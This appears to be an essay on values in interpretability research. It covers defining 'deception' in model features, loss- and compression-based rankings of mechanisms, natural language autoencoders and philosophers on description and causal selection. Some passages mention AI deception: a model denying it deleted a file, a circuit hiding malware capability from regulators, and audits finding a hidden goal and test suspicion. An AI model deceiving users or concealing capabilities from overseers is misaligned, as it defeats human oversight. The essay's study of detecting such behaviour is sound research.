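| The model denies deleting a file so that the user will believe it didn't | Yes, if its activations carry the information that it did | Yes, if models can have intentions |
| A character in the model's story tells a lie | Yes, if the lie contradicts such information | No |
| The model says only true things but leaves out a crucial one in order to mislead | No | Yes, if models can have intentions |
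| The model repeats a popular myth by mistake, although its activations also carry the right answer | Yes | No |

The neutral label leaves out the intention to mislead, which separates a lie from a story or a mistake. Researchers can't easily restore that intention to the definition, because it is highly controversial whether even the best models have intentions. They could instead use a weaker definition that counts any output that predictably misleads users as deception. But then, as Williams and colleagues observe, only the model's behaviour and its effect on users would matter. Detecting deception from a model's internals would require a richer definition.

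The neutral label can be disputed too, because researchers disagree about when information is "present" in a model. Several teams have trained classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is true, and one team took this as evidence of what the model believes. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state counts as a belief only if it drives the model's behaviour in a suitable way. By their standard, a feature could fit the neutral label even if the model doesn't believe the information its output contradicts. This disagreement isn't about whether lying is wrong, so the rewording does remove the moral part of the dispute.

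Developers still face a moral question when they decide what to do about a feature. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that conceal information. One keeps regulators from learning that the model can produce malware, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third withholds a possible diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. Developers should remove the first and keep the other two. They may remove too much if an interpretability tool labels all three "deception". If the label is "conceals information" instead, they have to work out which circuit is harmful by asking who loses from the concealment and whether that person had a right to know.

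### Fixing the definition in advance

Researchers often want to use a label in a larger claim, such as "training on users' ratings increases deception". Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls such claims "mixed". A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement. One of Alexandrova's examples is the finding that people with long commutes have lower well-being.

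Alexandrova thinks mixed claims belong in science but warns of two dangers. In "imposition", researchers build in values that the people they study have good reason to reject. In "inattention", they don't notice that they have made a value judgement. Automated labelling makes inattention especially easy, because a language model can label a feature "deception" without anyone deciding what the word means.

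One way to keep values out of a claim is to make it conditional, as in "If deception means making statements that contradict information present elsewhere in the model, then training on users' ratings increases it." Peters (2020) defends this approach in *Values in science*. If researchers define their terms in advance and keep the definitions explicit, their results hold or fail regardless of whether anyone endorses the values behind the definitions. For example, someone who thinks white lies are harmless and someone who thinks every lie is wrong can both count the statements that fit the definition, and they should get the same number.

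Alexandrova objects that this only moves the value judgement to the choice of definition, and that researchers must make such choices throughout a study. Someone studying deception would have to decide whether role play counts, then whether omissions do, and then how misleading an omission has to be. Peters answers that scientists can sometimes choose a definition for epistemic reasons, for example because nobody has studied it yet, or adopt the one that most people in a community accept. He also suggests that defining terms could count as happening before science begins.

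Peters is right that people who disagree about the ethics of lying can test the same conditional claim, but his reply applies only when the claim is stated with its condition. Someone who sees a feature called "deception" in a diagram will probably read the word in its ordinary sense, which includes an intention to mislead that the researchers never tested for.

Feature labelling also usually reverses the order Peters describes, because a person or model looks at the passages first and then finds a word for them. To benefit from his argument, researchers would have to write the definition first, then collect passages that fit it and similar ones that don't, and check whether the feature distinguishes between them.

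Alexandrova also recommends checking whether a claim depends on value judgements that people dispute. In this case, researchers could repeat the study with two definitions of deception, one that includes misleading omissions and one that excludes them. If training on users' ratings increases deception by both definitions, people who disagree about omissions can still accept the result. If it increases deception by only one, the researchers can't report that training increases "deception" without taking a side.

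## Attempts to let the model itself settle what matters

Researchers could avoid many of these disputes if they could derive a standard of importance from the network itself. They would report whatever ranked highest by that standard, and their opinions about lying or lending wouldn't affect the choice. People have looked for such a standard in a network's training, in the shortest description of its behaviour, in its calculations and, most recently, in text that a second model writes about it.

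### Contribution to the training loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −ln p over a large body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The unit is the nat, and lowering the loss on a token by one nat means multiplying its probability by about 2.7.

A researcher could remove each mechanism separately and rank them by how much the loss rises. This ranking arguably reflects the network itself better than a score on a task someone picked, because training set the weights by lowering this loss. People who disagree about what matters could also run the same experiment and get the same numbers. In *Dmitry's Koan*, Vaintrob (2025) considers a version of this idea in which a mechanism deserves an explanation if an idealized copy of it would help lower the network's loss.

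But an average gives little weight to anything rare. Suppose a model has a punctuation habit that it uses all the time and a dangerous behaviour that it almost never needs:

| Behaviour | How often the text calls for it | Worth each time | Contribution per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation habit | Once in 20 tokens | 0.1 nats | 0.005 nats |
| Dangerous behaviour | Once in 10 million tokens | 5 nats | 0.0000005 nats |

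When the dangerous behaviour is needed, it multiplies the probability of the right token by about 148, while the punctuation habit multiplies it by only 1.1. The habit still contributes ten thousand times as much to the average because it is needed far more often. A list short enough to read would therefore leave out the dangerous behaviour, even though it would be needed about 100 times a day in a service that generated a billion similar tokens daily.

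The developers also chose the loss and the data. A toy network in Bal (2026), *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows how much this can matter. The network had to squeeze 32 input numbers through a layer of only eight and then rebuild them. Each input was zero 95% of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss was

L = Σ 0.9ⁱ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is an input and x̂ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of it. An error on the last input therefore cost about 4% as much as the same error on the first. After training, the network represented 22 of the inputs well and had completely dropped the ten with the lowest weights.

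Bal points out that no one told the network which inputs to drop. But all 32 inputs had the same statistics, so they differed only in their weight in the loss. If Bal had reversed the order of the weights, the network should have dropped inputs from the other end of the list.

Developers of language models indirectly weight each behaviour when they decide how much fiction, code and medical text to include in the training data. If they double the share of text that calls for a behaviour, they double its contribution to reducing the average loss, as long as it reduces the loss by the same amount each time. They may make these decisions for commercial or moral reasons. A researcher who ranks mechanisms by how much they reduce the loss can therefore keep their own priorities out of the ranking only by adopting the developers' priorities.

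For a model trained in several stages, it isn't clear which loss to use. Vaintrob notes that fine-tuning (further training for a particular use, such as conversation) worsens the original loss in unpredictable ways. A mechanism that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests could fail to help it predict ordinary web pages, or even make its predictions worse.

### The shortest description

A researcher could look for the shortest description that reproduces the network's behaviour and report whatever it contains, instead of ranking mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate structure with compressibility. A pendulum's motion has structure because an equation and a starting position can replace a long list of observations, whereas no short description can replace a list of random numbers. The shortest description would leave out noise and determine the units of explanation, so no one would have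 to choose between neurons, heads and features.

One difficulty is that a description has to be in some language. A theorem from the 1960s limits how much this matters. If K₁(x) and K₂(x) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of x in two general-purpose programming languages, then

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the languages but not on x. The reason is that a description in one language also works in the other if it comes with a translation program, which has a fixed length. For a very long x, the choice of language therefore makes little difference to the length of the shortest description.

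The choice of language can still change which description is shortest. Suppose one account of a network takes 10,000 bits and a rival takes 10,300. If the rival depends heavily on sines and cosines, switching to a language that has them built in could save it 500 bits and make it the shorter account. The theorem allows this whenever c is large compared with the difference between the accounts.

A researcher also has to choose what the description should reproduce. The shortest description of the modular addition network's outputs would be something like "add the numbers and keep the remainder". That is accurate, but it leaves out the waves the network uses to get the answer. To include them, the researcher would have to require the description to reproduce the activations as well.

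Reproducing activations exactly would take an enormous number of bits, so the researcher has to allow some error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this trade-off to rate-distortion theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how far data can be compressed at a given level of error. In a standard example, the data are independent numbers from a bell curve with variance σ². The smallest number of bits per number that keeps the average squared error down to D is

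R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

as long as D is no larger than σ². Each time the researcher halves the permitted error, the description needs another half a bit per number. This is true at every level of error, so the formula gives no reason to stop at one level rather than another. The curve for a real network might have a bend that suggests a stopping point, but that would be a discovery about the network and not a consequence of preferring short descriptions.

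Choosing the shortest description of the model can also leave out the rare behaviour. Suppose that a complete description consists of rules plus corrections for every token they predict badly, and that stating a rule for either behaviour in the table takes 1,000 bits. The punctuation rule saves 0.14 bits each time it applies, so including it shortens the description once the text exceeds about 140,000 tokens. The rule for the dangerous behaviour saves 7.2 bits each time, but it applies so rarely that the text must exceed about 1.4 billion tokens. For a shorter text, the shortest description will leave that rule out.

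### The network's own calculation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a target that doesn't need a ranking, which they call the "ur-explanation". This is the idealized explanation of a model's behaviour on a range of inputs, in terms of the structures the model learned. It is the target for explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate values in a researcher's account to closely match the model's activations at each layer. By this standard, "add the numbers and keep the remainder" is a poor explanation of the modular addition network, and the account based on waves is a good one.

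To argue that networks contain something like this, they adapt the "no miracles" argument, which Hilary Putnam and others used to defend the view that science describes a real world:

1. The best scientific theories make very accurate new predictions. This would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth, so they are probably close to it, and the things they describe probably exist.
2. A trained network does much the same job as a theory, because it condenses data and makes predictions about new cases. Its success would be a miracle if its internal representations didn't correspond to anything in the world, so it probably contains real representations and a real method of using them.
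3. A researcher's account of the network is also a theory. If it predicts the activations at every layer, and the representations it describes pass causal tests, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

The third step is useful because it lets researchers find out when they are wrong. An account that predicts the outputs but not the intermediate activations fails the test, whatever its author hoped to find.

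Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but these steps don't establish that. It wouldn't be surprising if two different accounts both predicted the activations well, just as several rival circuits can pass the same tests.

A better argument for a single correct explanation starts from the fact that a network performs only one series of arithmetic operations on any given input. But a full record of those operations doesn't explain what the network is doing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place explanatory faithfulness at a higher level, using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a calculation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical process that carries it out. Someone has to group millions of numbers into meaningful steps to get from the arithmetic to an algorithm, and there may be more than one good way to do so.

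Even a unique ur-explanation wouldn't settle what to report. For a large language model, it would cover grammar, recipes, chess and threats, and being part of the calculation doesn't make one of these more important than another. It also depends on the range of inputs, so a researcher who studies the model on poems and one who studies it on tax questions would look for different ur-explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this limit and think no general algorithm could find explanations that are best for every model, set of inputs and purpose.

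### A natural scale of precision

The ur-explanation test requires a "close" match, but which description is shortest depends on how much error is acceptable. Vaintrob argues that every interpretation of a network is "at a given scale of precision," a point Jake Mendel named "Dmitry's koan." Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that an interpreter must also choose how to measure precision, and that both choices depend on the interpreter's goals.

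Vaintrob describes two absurd extremes of explanation. Simple statistics about which token tends to follow the previous two or three can account for almost all the difference in loss between an untrained network and a version of Llama with 80 billion weights. But a model that used only these statistics would predict text worse than GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, so they hardly explain Llama. At the other extreme, an exact explanation would have to cover all the noise the network picked up from its data, its random starting point and its training.

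Counting only what lowers the loss still includes too much detail. Networks often have spare capacity to memorize individual training examples, and each memorized example lowers the training loss slightly. Measuring the loss on new text excludes most of these, but not all. If fans have posted the same line from an obscure story on dozens of websites, it will probably appear in both the training text and the new text. Vaintrob thinks an ideal explanation would mention only that the model has memorized some such quotes.

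Vaintrob proposes finding a better level of precision by damaging the network in a controlled way, called natural degradation. A researcher picks a somewhat higher loss, then randomly samples a network with this loss and with weights close to the original ones. The sampling method combines ordinary training steps with random ones, and takes more compute than fine-tuning a model but less than retraining it. It should remove the mechanisms that take a lot of information to specify but lower the loss only a little, and keep the more general ones. The researcher then repeats the original experiment on the degraded network. If a circuit is still there, it is probably one of the more general parts of the model.

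Vaintrob suggests raising the loss by its "natural scale", the difference between the model's loss and that of a much better model. For example, if a model has a loss of 2.0 nats and the best available model has a loss of 1.8, the researcher would raise the loss by about 0.2 nats.

This is the most practical of the proposals so far, because researchers can vary one setting and run an experiment at each value. It would help show whether a circuit is a general mechanism or a quirk. But it is designed to first remove details that are rarely needed and take long to describe, and by this measure a rare dangerous behaviour can score the same as a memorized line from an obscure story. If the two rules in the earlier example are equally long, the punctuation habit lowers the loss ten thousand times as much as the dangerous behaviour does, so the dangerous behaviour should disappear much sooner. It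 might survive if it relied on abilities the model also uses for other things, but a separate mechanism for it probably wouldn't.

The natural scale also depends on another model, so the release of a better one changes the scale for the old network even though the network itself is the same. In the comments, Vaintrob conceded that natural scales are much too fine for most current experiments, and recommended degrading a network as far as possible while the effect of interest is still visible. That may be good experimental practice, but the level of precision then depends on which effect the researcher chooses to study.

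Commenters raised other problems:

- **Which complexity to vary:** One commenter observed that limiting a model's size and limiting its training data could give different ideas of what is general. A small model might learn the most important parts of the data and skip the rest, while a model with little data might learn a rough version of everything.
- **Sudden changes:** The same commenter pointed out that some mechanisms may appear only once a model is large enough. The circuits in a weaker model would then not be simpler versions of those in a stronger one.
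- **What "maximally general" means:** Another commenter asked how to compare a network that has some very general and some memorized circuits with one whose circuits all fall somewhere in between. Both could have the same loss.

Vaintrob partly agreed. The proposal draws on physics, where heating hydrogen gas breaks up the molecules but leaves the atoms intact. Vaintrob says that different physical forces matter at temperatures many orders of magnitude apart, which makes their effects easier to separate. Vaintrob expects most mechanisms in neural networks to break down less neatly, and two samples with the same loss could lose different circuits. The original post also acknowledged that loss might not be the best measure of precision and that better scales probably exist for many purposes.

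### Natural language autoencoders

A more recent method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses a trained model to write the explanation in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic wrote that researchers still have to work out what the results of earlier interpretability tools mean.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h (the list of numbers at one layer and one token) and writes a text z about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both to minimize the average of

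‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's answer. The text therefore takes the place of the sparse code in an SAE. No one labels the activations or tells the verbalizer which concepts to look for, and a detail should survive if it helps the reconstructor.

The method has found things no one was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's text mentioned Russian well before the model switched languages, which suggested that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The researchers doubt they would have thought of the right question with a tool that only answers questions.

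Editing the NLA's text can also change what the model writes. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers replaced the rabbit words in the text with mouse words, then used the difference between the two texts to change the model's activations. The model then used "mouse" or "house" as the rhyme in about half of its attempts.

People still make many of the choices that determine what the text contains:

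| Choice | What Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did | What difference it made |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Trained each NLA on one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model | In a model with a hidden goal, NLAs at this depth mentioned individual quirks but not the idea behind them. An earlier layer revealed it. |
| Tokens | Sampled 50 tokens from each response when checking whether a model suspected a test | In one test, they detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it |
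| First examples | Trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 | The style of the summaries lasted through the rest of training |
| Length | Limited the text to under 500 tokens | The verbalizer couldn't copy out a long passage in full |

The researchers picked the earlier layer after other work had already located a relevant feature there. An auditor without that knowledge might have used the usual depth and missed the main finding.

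The first examples are the closest thing to an explicit statement of what matters. The researchers asked Claude to read a passage and identify, in order of importance, the "4-5 most important features" that a language model would use to predict what comes next. Their prompt suggested types of feature to consider, such as grammar, genre and logical connections, and they admit that it "leads the witness" and builds unknown biases into the method.

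The training objective alone doesn't favour readable text. In early experiments without a starting style, some NLAs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore gave the verbalizer a style to start from and penalized it for moving too far from that style. Training for reconstruction may then change what an account includes, but the account's initial form comes from another model.

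The objective also allows false statements. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, just as a shelf number lets a librarian find a book without describing its contents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs often produced false claims about the passage the model had read, though general themes were more reliable than details. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones on average, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. They therefore advise looking for themes and for claims that recur at several tokens. This advice is sensible, but it adds another stage of selection, which may exclude a true detail that appears only once.

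In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out that two explanations can allow different sets of activations and still earn the same best possible reward. Suppose an activation is a single number. One text implies that it is −1 or 1, with equal probability. Another implies that it is 0 three-quarters of the time, and otherwise −2 or 2 with equal probability. In both cases the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the texts earn the same reward although they mean different things. Lek and colleagues instead train the verbalizer using the whole range of activations that fit a text. On three families of models, this limited the growth of false claims while keeping the gains in useful information.

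Better reconstruction can even make the text less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested them repeatedly during training. With almost every wording of the question they tried, Qwen guessed the date of a book, or a writer's age or native language, more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the original passage. All of their measures improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the text became less likely to reveal when a passage was written or how the model had solved a maths problem, even though the reconstructions kept getting better.

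Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for reconstruction may replace this information. The dangerous behaviour posed a similar problem, since it mattered a great deal to an auditor but had very little effect on the average training loss. The parallel isn't exact, because an NLA's explanations can include ideas that never appear in its own training text. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit, an NLA trained only on generic text still revealed the hidden goal, probably because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model that had the goal.

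To reduce the work of reading long texts, Bazzani and Mossing also averaged activations over several tokens before describing them. Averaging over more tokens made it harder to find a model's secret word, because the word was mostly detectable at one point in the text. But it also made invented facts easier to notice, until the average covered more than the invented passage. An auditor who has to pick one number of tokens is therefore also choosing which of these problems to detect better.

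Bazzani and Mossing want future training objectives to track usefulness on practical tasks more closely. An NLA trained that way would probably be a better auditing tool, but someone would first have to decide which tasks count.

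## Whether a true answer to a chosen question can still be neutral

All the attempts to find a standard of importance in the network itself still required someone to choose. The value-free ideal allows people to choose a question according to their values, as long as those values don't affect the answer. Several philosophers have argued that values do affect the answer, because any account of a thing leaves out most of what is true about it, and people decide what to leave out according to what they care about. These arguments are older than interpretability research and don't all support the same conclusion.

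### Description as choice

In *Description as Choice* (1980), the economist Amartya Sen argued that describing something requires choosing, from all the statements about it that could be true, those relevant to some purpose. Many social scientists considered description the easy part of their work. Marcus, Love and Best (2016), in *Building a Better Description*, quote Sen's remark that calling a work "purely descriptive" was not normally high praise.

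Mukherjee and Mukherjee (2003), in *Metodología de la economía*, explain this using the productivity of wheat. The farmer's training, the soil, the season and the microorganisms that grow in that season may all be relevant, and the list could go on indefinitely. A ministry that trains farmers and a company that sells fertilizer would choose different facts from that list, and both descriptions could be entirely true.

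Sen concluded that truth is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good description, because a true statement can be useless and a simplification can help people see what matters. In his work on whether industries should rely more on labour or on machines, Sen assumed that workers spend all their wages. As Mukherjee and Mukherjee point out, the assumption is obviously false, but the theory was still useful for prediction and planning.

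### Significant truths

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that scientists look for significant truths rather than every truth. Most truths, such as the number of grains of sand on a particular beach, aren't worth knowing. Scientists therefore don't choose questions only because they haven't found the whole truth yet. A truth's significance depends on people's practical needs and on what they are curious about, both of which change over time.

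Kitcher compares science to map-making. The London Underground map distorts distances but correctly shows which stations are connected, while a geological map of the city shows the rocks and may leave out the stations. Each can be accurate by its own conventions, and no ideal atlas contains everything anyone could want from a map. Marcus and colleagues recall a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers make a map as large as the empire it represents, and later generations abandon it as useless. A full trace of a network's calculation is similarly too detailed to be useful.

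However, Kitcher also thinks that once people have agreed on what a map's symbols mean, the territory determines whether the map is correct. One cartographer might map the railways because she loves trains, and another because he wants to bomb the tracks, but both should draw the same lines. Kitcher's argument therefore shows that values influence which maps exist, but it gives no reason to think that a map is accurate only for people who share the map-maker's values.

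### Two questions about Mary

Bas van Fraassen gave the choice of question a precise form in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and represents the question as

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the fact to be explained. X is the contrast class, which contains P and its alternatives. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of fact can count as an answer. A statement A answers the question if A is true and bears the relation R to P and its alternatives. The question presupposes that P is true and the alternatives are false.

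In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) gives the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the question is why Adam ate it rather than someone else, a good answer is that no one else was there. If the question is why he ate the apple rather than another food, a good answer is that there was pie but Adam is watching his diet. The two answers don't conflict, because they answer different questions that share the same wording.

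The IOI sentence about Mary and John also raises at least two questions:

| | Why "Mary" rather than "John"? | Why a name rather than another word? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The model prefers "Mary" | The model prefers a name |
| Alternatives | It prefers "John" | It prefers a word such as "the" |
| A suitable measure | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | Total probability of the names |
| Answer | Heads that detect the repeated name, turn attention away from it and copy the other one | Components that favour names in all sentences of this kind, including some outside the 26-head circuit |

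A component can be crucial to one answer and irrelevant to the other. Suppose the logits are 5 for "Mary", 2 for "John" and 4 for "the", and every other word has negligible probability. If one component adds 3 to the logit of each name, then removing it leaves 2 for "Mary" and −1 for "John". The difference between the names is still 3, so this component doesn't help explain why the model ranks "Mary" above "John". But the total probability of the two names falls from 74% to 12%, and "the" becomes the most likely word.

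The relevance relation also affects the answer. In the table, a component is relevant if changing its activity changes the measure. Someone interested in training could ask why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John" and expect an answer about its training text. Räz suggests classifying explanations by both what they explain and what they use to explain it. This would separate answers based on the trained model alone from those that also draw on how developers trained it.

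All these answers can be true at once. A complete account of how the model calculates its outputs would contain the answers to both questions in the table, and Räz notes that a global explanation generally makes contrastive ones superfluous. But no one could take in such an account of a large model, so people still have to ask narrower questions.

### Choosing one cause among many

When a cigarette starts a house fire, an investigator will usually name it as the cause, although the fire also needed fuel and oxygen. In *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988), Germund Hesslow reviewed the rules that philosophers and psychologists had proposed for selecting one cause among many, such as naming the unusual condition or the one that people can control. He argued that the choice depends on what we compare the event with. The cigarette explains why the house burned down today and not yesterday,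 when it contained just as much oxygen. If we compare the house with a similar one on the moon, which would not have burned, the explanation is oxygen.

The 12 neurons that Yavuz found in Qwen3-0.6B are like the oxygen in a fire, since the model relies on them no matter which capital it has to name. An ablation experiment compares the model's normal behavior with its behavior when some of its activity is replaced, so by choosing the replacement, researchers also choose what kind of cause they can find.

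On Hesslow's account, people could make the comparison for purely intellectual reasons. Experiments by Joshua Knobe and others suggest that norms also influence it. In one story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants are allowed to take but professors are not. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none when she needs to write down an important message. Participants tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did, although both had taken a pen.

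In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe tested whether participants only wanted to blame the professor, using a story that ends well. A patient can receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign a form. The pharmacist follows the rules, but the doctor signs despite a hospital policy against using the drug in such cases. The patient recovers, and participants were more willing to say that the doctor's decision caused the recovery than that the pharmacist's did. Since there was no harm to blame anyone for, this is good evidence that breaking a norm can affect causal judgements even without a wish to blame.

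The norm doesn't have to be moral. In another of Hitchcock and Knobe's stories, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch a battery at the same time, but only one of them is supposed to touch it. People tended to name the wire that wasn't supposed to touch the battery as the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people judge causes by imagining how things could have gone differently, and find it more natural to imagine the abnormal event not happening. On this view, norms affect which dependence people pick out, but not the dependences themselves.

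Similar disagreements could arise about a model that tells a user how to make a poison. Suppose it answered because its chemistry features were active and its refusal features were not, and changing either would have prevented the answer. Someone who thinks the model should never have learned this chemistry might call that knowledge the cause, while someone who thinks it should know chemistry but refuse such requests might blame the missing refusal. An attribution graph would normally show the chemistry features and leave out the inactive refusal features, whatever the researchers thought the model should have done.

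The participants in these experiments read short stories, and an ablation score doesn't depend on anyone's rules about pens or drugs. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that norms influence how researchers rank components. Norms are more likely to influence researchers when they describe a ranking in words and write that one component "caused" a failure or was "responsible" for it.

### Weber's defence

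In his 1904 essay on objectivity in social science, Max Weber argued that researchers choose what to study according to their values, but that their results can still be objective. Reality is inexhaustible, he wrote, so historians and economists can study only a small part of it. They select a part that seems culturally significant, which depends on their values. But Weber held that once they have settled on a question, a correct proof should convince anyone who wants to know the truth, even a person from another culture who rejects the ideals that made the question seem worth asking.

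Applied to interpretability, his defence is about a conditional claim:

If researchers study behaviour B on inputs D, replace the activity of removed components with r, and measure the output by M, then removing the components in S changes M by more than t.

People who disagree about whether B is worth studying can run the same experiment and should get the same result. If they don't, one of them has made a mistake, or the claim leaves out a condition that matters. The section before last considered the same strategy of stating the conditions for claims about deception, where the condition was a definition. The strategy works better here because B, D, r, M and t can all be exact, whereas people who agree on a definition of deception may still disagree about how to apply it.

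The conditional form also resolves some apparent disagreements. Several circuits can pass the same tests, so two researchers can name different components and both be right. Researchers who use different replacements can also reach different conclusions about whether Yavuz's neurons "matter", but those conclusions contradict each other only if the researchers leave out the conditions.

But people usually want to drop the conditions. A developer who is deciding whether to release a model needs to know which components matter for that decision, so someone has to judge that the behaviour, replacement and measure suit its purpose. Experiments can help, for example by showing that zero is a bad replacement for finding out how the model tells capitals apart, but they can't establish that the developer ought to care about telling capitals apart.

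### Relative to interests, or dependent on values

Weber's defence works because a claim can depend on someone's interests without depending on their values. Which hospital is nearest depends on where a person is, and only someone who needs a hospital is likely to ask. But the answer is a matter of fact, and even a person who disapproves of hospitals would have to give the same answer. By contrast, a weed is roughly a plant growing where people don't want it, so two gardeners can agree completely about a plant's biology and still disagree about whether it's a weed.

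We can test whether an answer is neutral by keeping the question the same and changing the values of the person who answers it. "How much does the logit difference fall if we replace this head's activity with its average?" passes, since the answer stays the same. "Who caused the pen shortage?" may fail, because people who think professors should be free to take pens could reasonably name a different cause. "What would have happened if the professor had not taken a pen?" would pass.

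Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, argues that social and ethical values matter for judging explanations of AI decisions. Her example is Nora, a competent applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Nora's question "Why?" could be about any of five things:

- how large and inclusive the training data were
- how the algorithm learned from them
- how it reasons, given details such as its loss function
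- how it represents Nora as a set of measured features
- which of those features the prediction depends on

Kasirzadeh observes that most methods for explaining AI address only the algorithm's reasoning or the applicant's features. Nora, a rejected job applicant, might learn from such a method that she would have got the job if she had stayed longer with her last employer, but not that people like her were missing from the training data.

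The example is good evidence that values matter when we decide which explanation Nora should receive, but it doesn't show that the answer about her last job is true only from the employer's point of view. Nora could check it by submitting a changed application, and she would get the same result as the employer. So there can be a neutral answer to whether an explanation is correct, even if there isn't one to whether it is a good explanation to give Nora.

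### Misleading with true statements

Weber's defence is about individual claims, but readers usually get a set of them. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Knowledge, Human Interests, and Objectivity in Feminist Epistemology* (1995) that an account can consist entirely of true statements and still be biased, by presenting a part as representative of the whole. For example, a job reference could truthfully list the 40 days on which someone arrived early and leave out the 60 on which they were absent.

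Feminist philosophers have often criticized research for this kind of omission. One of their complaints, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, is that some theories of society make women's activities and interests invisible. National accounts, for example, leave out most unpaid housework and childcare. According to Mukherjee and Mukherjee, Sen similarly objected that national product measures opulence and not the standard of living, which depends on things like life expectancy, infant mortality, schooling and housing. A planner who relied on national product alone would miss information that is vital for distributing resources.

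Sen's own work shows how a deliberate selection can turn into a broader claim. *Amartya Sen as a social and political theorist* (2023) discusses his writing on argument and public reasoning in Indian history. Sen openly said that he emphasized this tradition because others had neglected it and because it could support democracy and secularism. But he sometimes went further and claimed that the subcontinent has a "particularly strong tradition" of dialogue. The article criticizes this claim as strained because it treats the emperors Ashoka and Akbar, whom Sen admires for their openness to debate, as if they had been typical rulers. The examples may all be accurate, but they can't support a comparison with other regions without evidence about those regions and about India's less tolerant rulers.

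An interpretability team could make the same mistake without cherry-picking among its results. Its report might accurately describe ten circuits in a chatbot, for tasks such as closing brackets, adding numbers and choosing pronouns. If the team studied no other behaviour, it has hidden no failures. But a reader who wants to know whether the chatbot is safe might conclude that its inner workings are harmless, which the report doesn't support.

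Whether an omission is misleading can be a matter of fact if we know what the reader wants to find out. An omission misleads if the missing information would have changed the reader's answer. The report on ten circuits may leave out nothing important for a reader who wants to know how the chatbot closes brackets. But a team that writes for several kinds of readers has to decide whose questions to anticipate, and it can't decide that by checking whether each sentence is true.

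A defender of value-freedom could say that the team is responsible only for what it claims, and that it never claimed the ten circuits were representative. This defence is fair if the team states clearly what it didn't study, but much less convincing if it calls its report "How the chatbot works", since that title implies the circuits are representative.

The contrast in a question can also hide things that need explaining. Räz discusses a person who receives an unfavourable decision from an algorithm and asks which small changes to their data would have reversed it. This question takes the algorithm for granted. Someone might instead ask why the organization uses this algorithm rather than another, or why it leaves such decisions to algorithms at all. The things a contrast excludes, Räz writes, "may be exactly those that need to be explained". In Nora's case, the narrower question directs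 attention to what she could have done differently and away from what the employer could have done. Every answer to it may be correct, but if the employer answers no other questions, its choice of contrast makes the rejection look like her responsibility.

### Assumptions that nobody states

The conditional claim holds for everyone only if researchers state all the conditions that matter. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Helen Longino gave a reason to doubt that they can. She argued that data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions about how the two are connected. One of her examples is the chipped stones that archaeologists have found near early human remains. The stones alone couldn't show who had used them. Some researchers took them as evidence that men's hunting drove human evolution. Others thought that women had made such tools to gather and prepare food,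 and so took them as evidence that women's activities were at least as important.

Ablation experiments also rely on background assumptions. When Yavuz set the 12 neurons to zero, the preference for the right capital weakened. This is evidence that the neurons carry information about capitals only if setting them to zero removes nothing else important. That assumption had no obvious connection to anyone's values, and a second experiment showed that it was wrong. So although values can enter through background assumptions, they don't always.

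Assumptions are harder to notice when everyone in a field shares them. Putting men at the centre may have seemed so natural to the archaeologists who saw the stones as hunting tools that they didn't notice they were assuming it. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) describes something similar in computer science. In 2012, a neural network did very well in the ImageNet challenge, an image classification contest. Dotan and Milli argue that the field then adopted neural networks and also began to judge methods mainly in settings with plenty of data and computing power, where neural networks do best.

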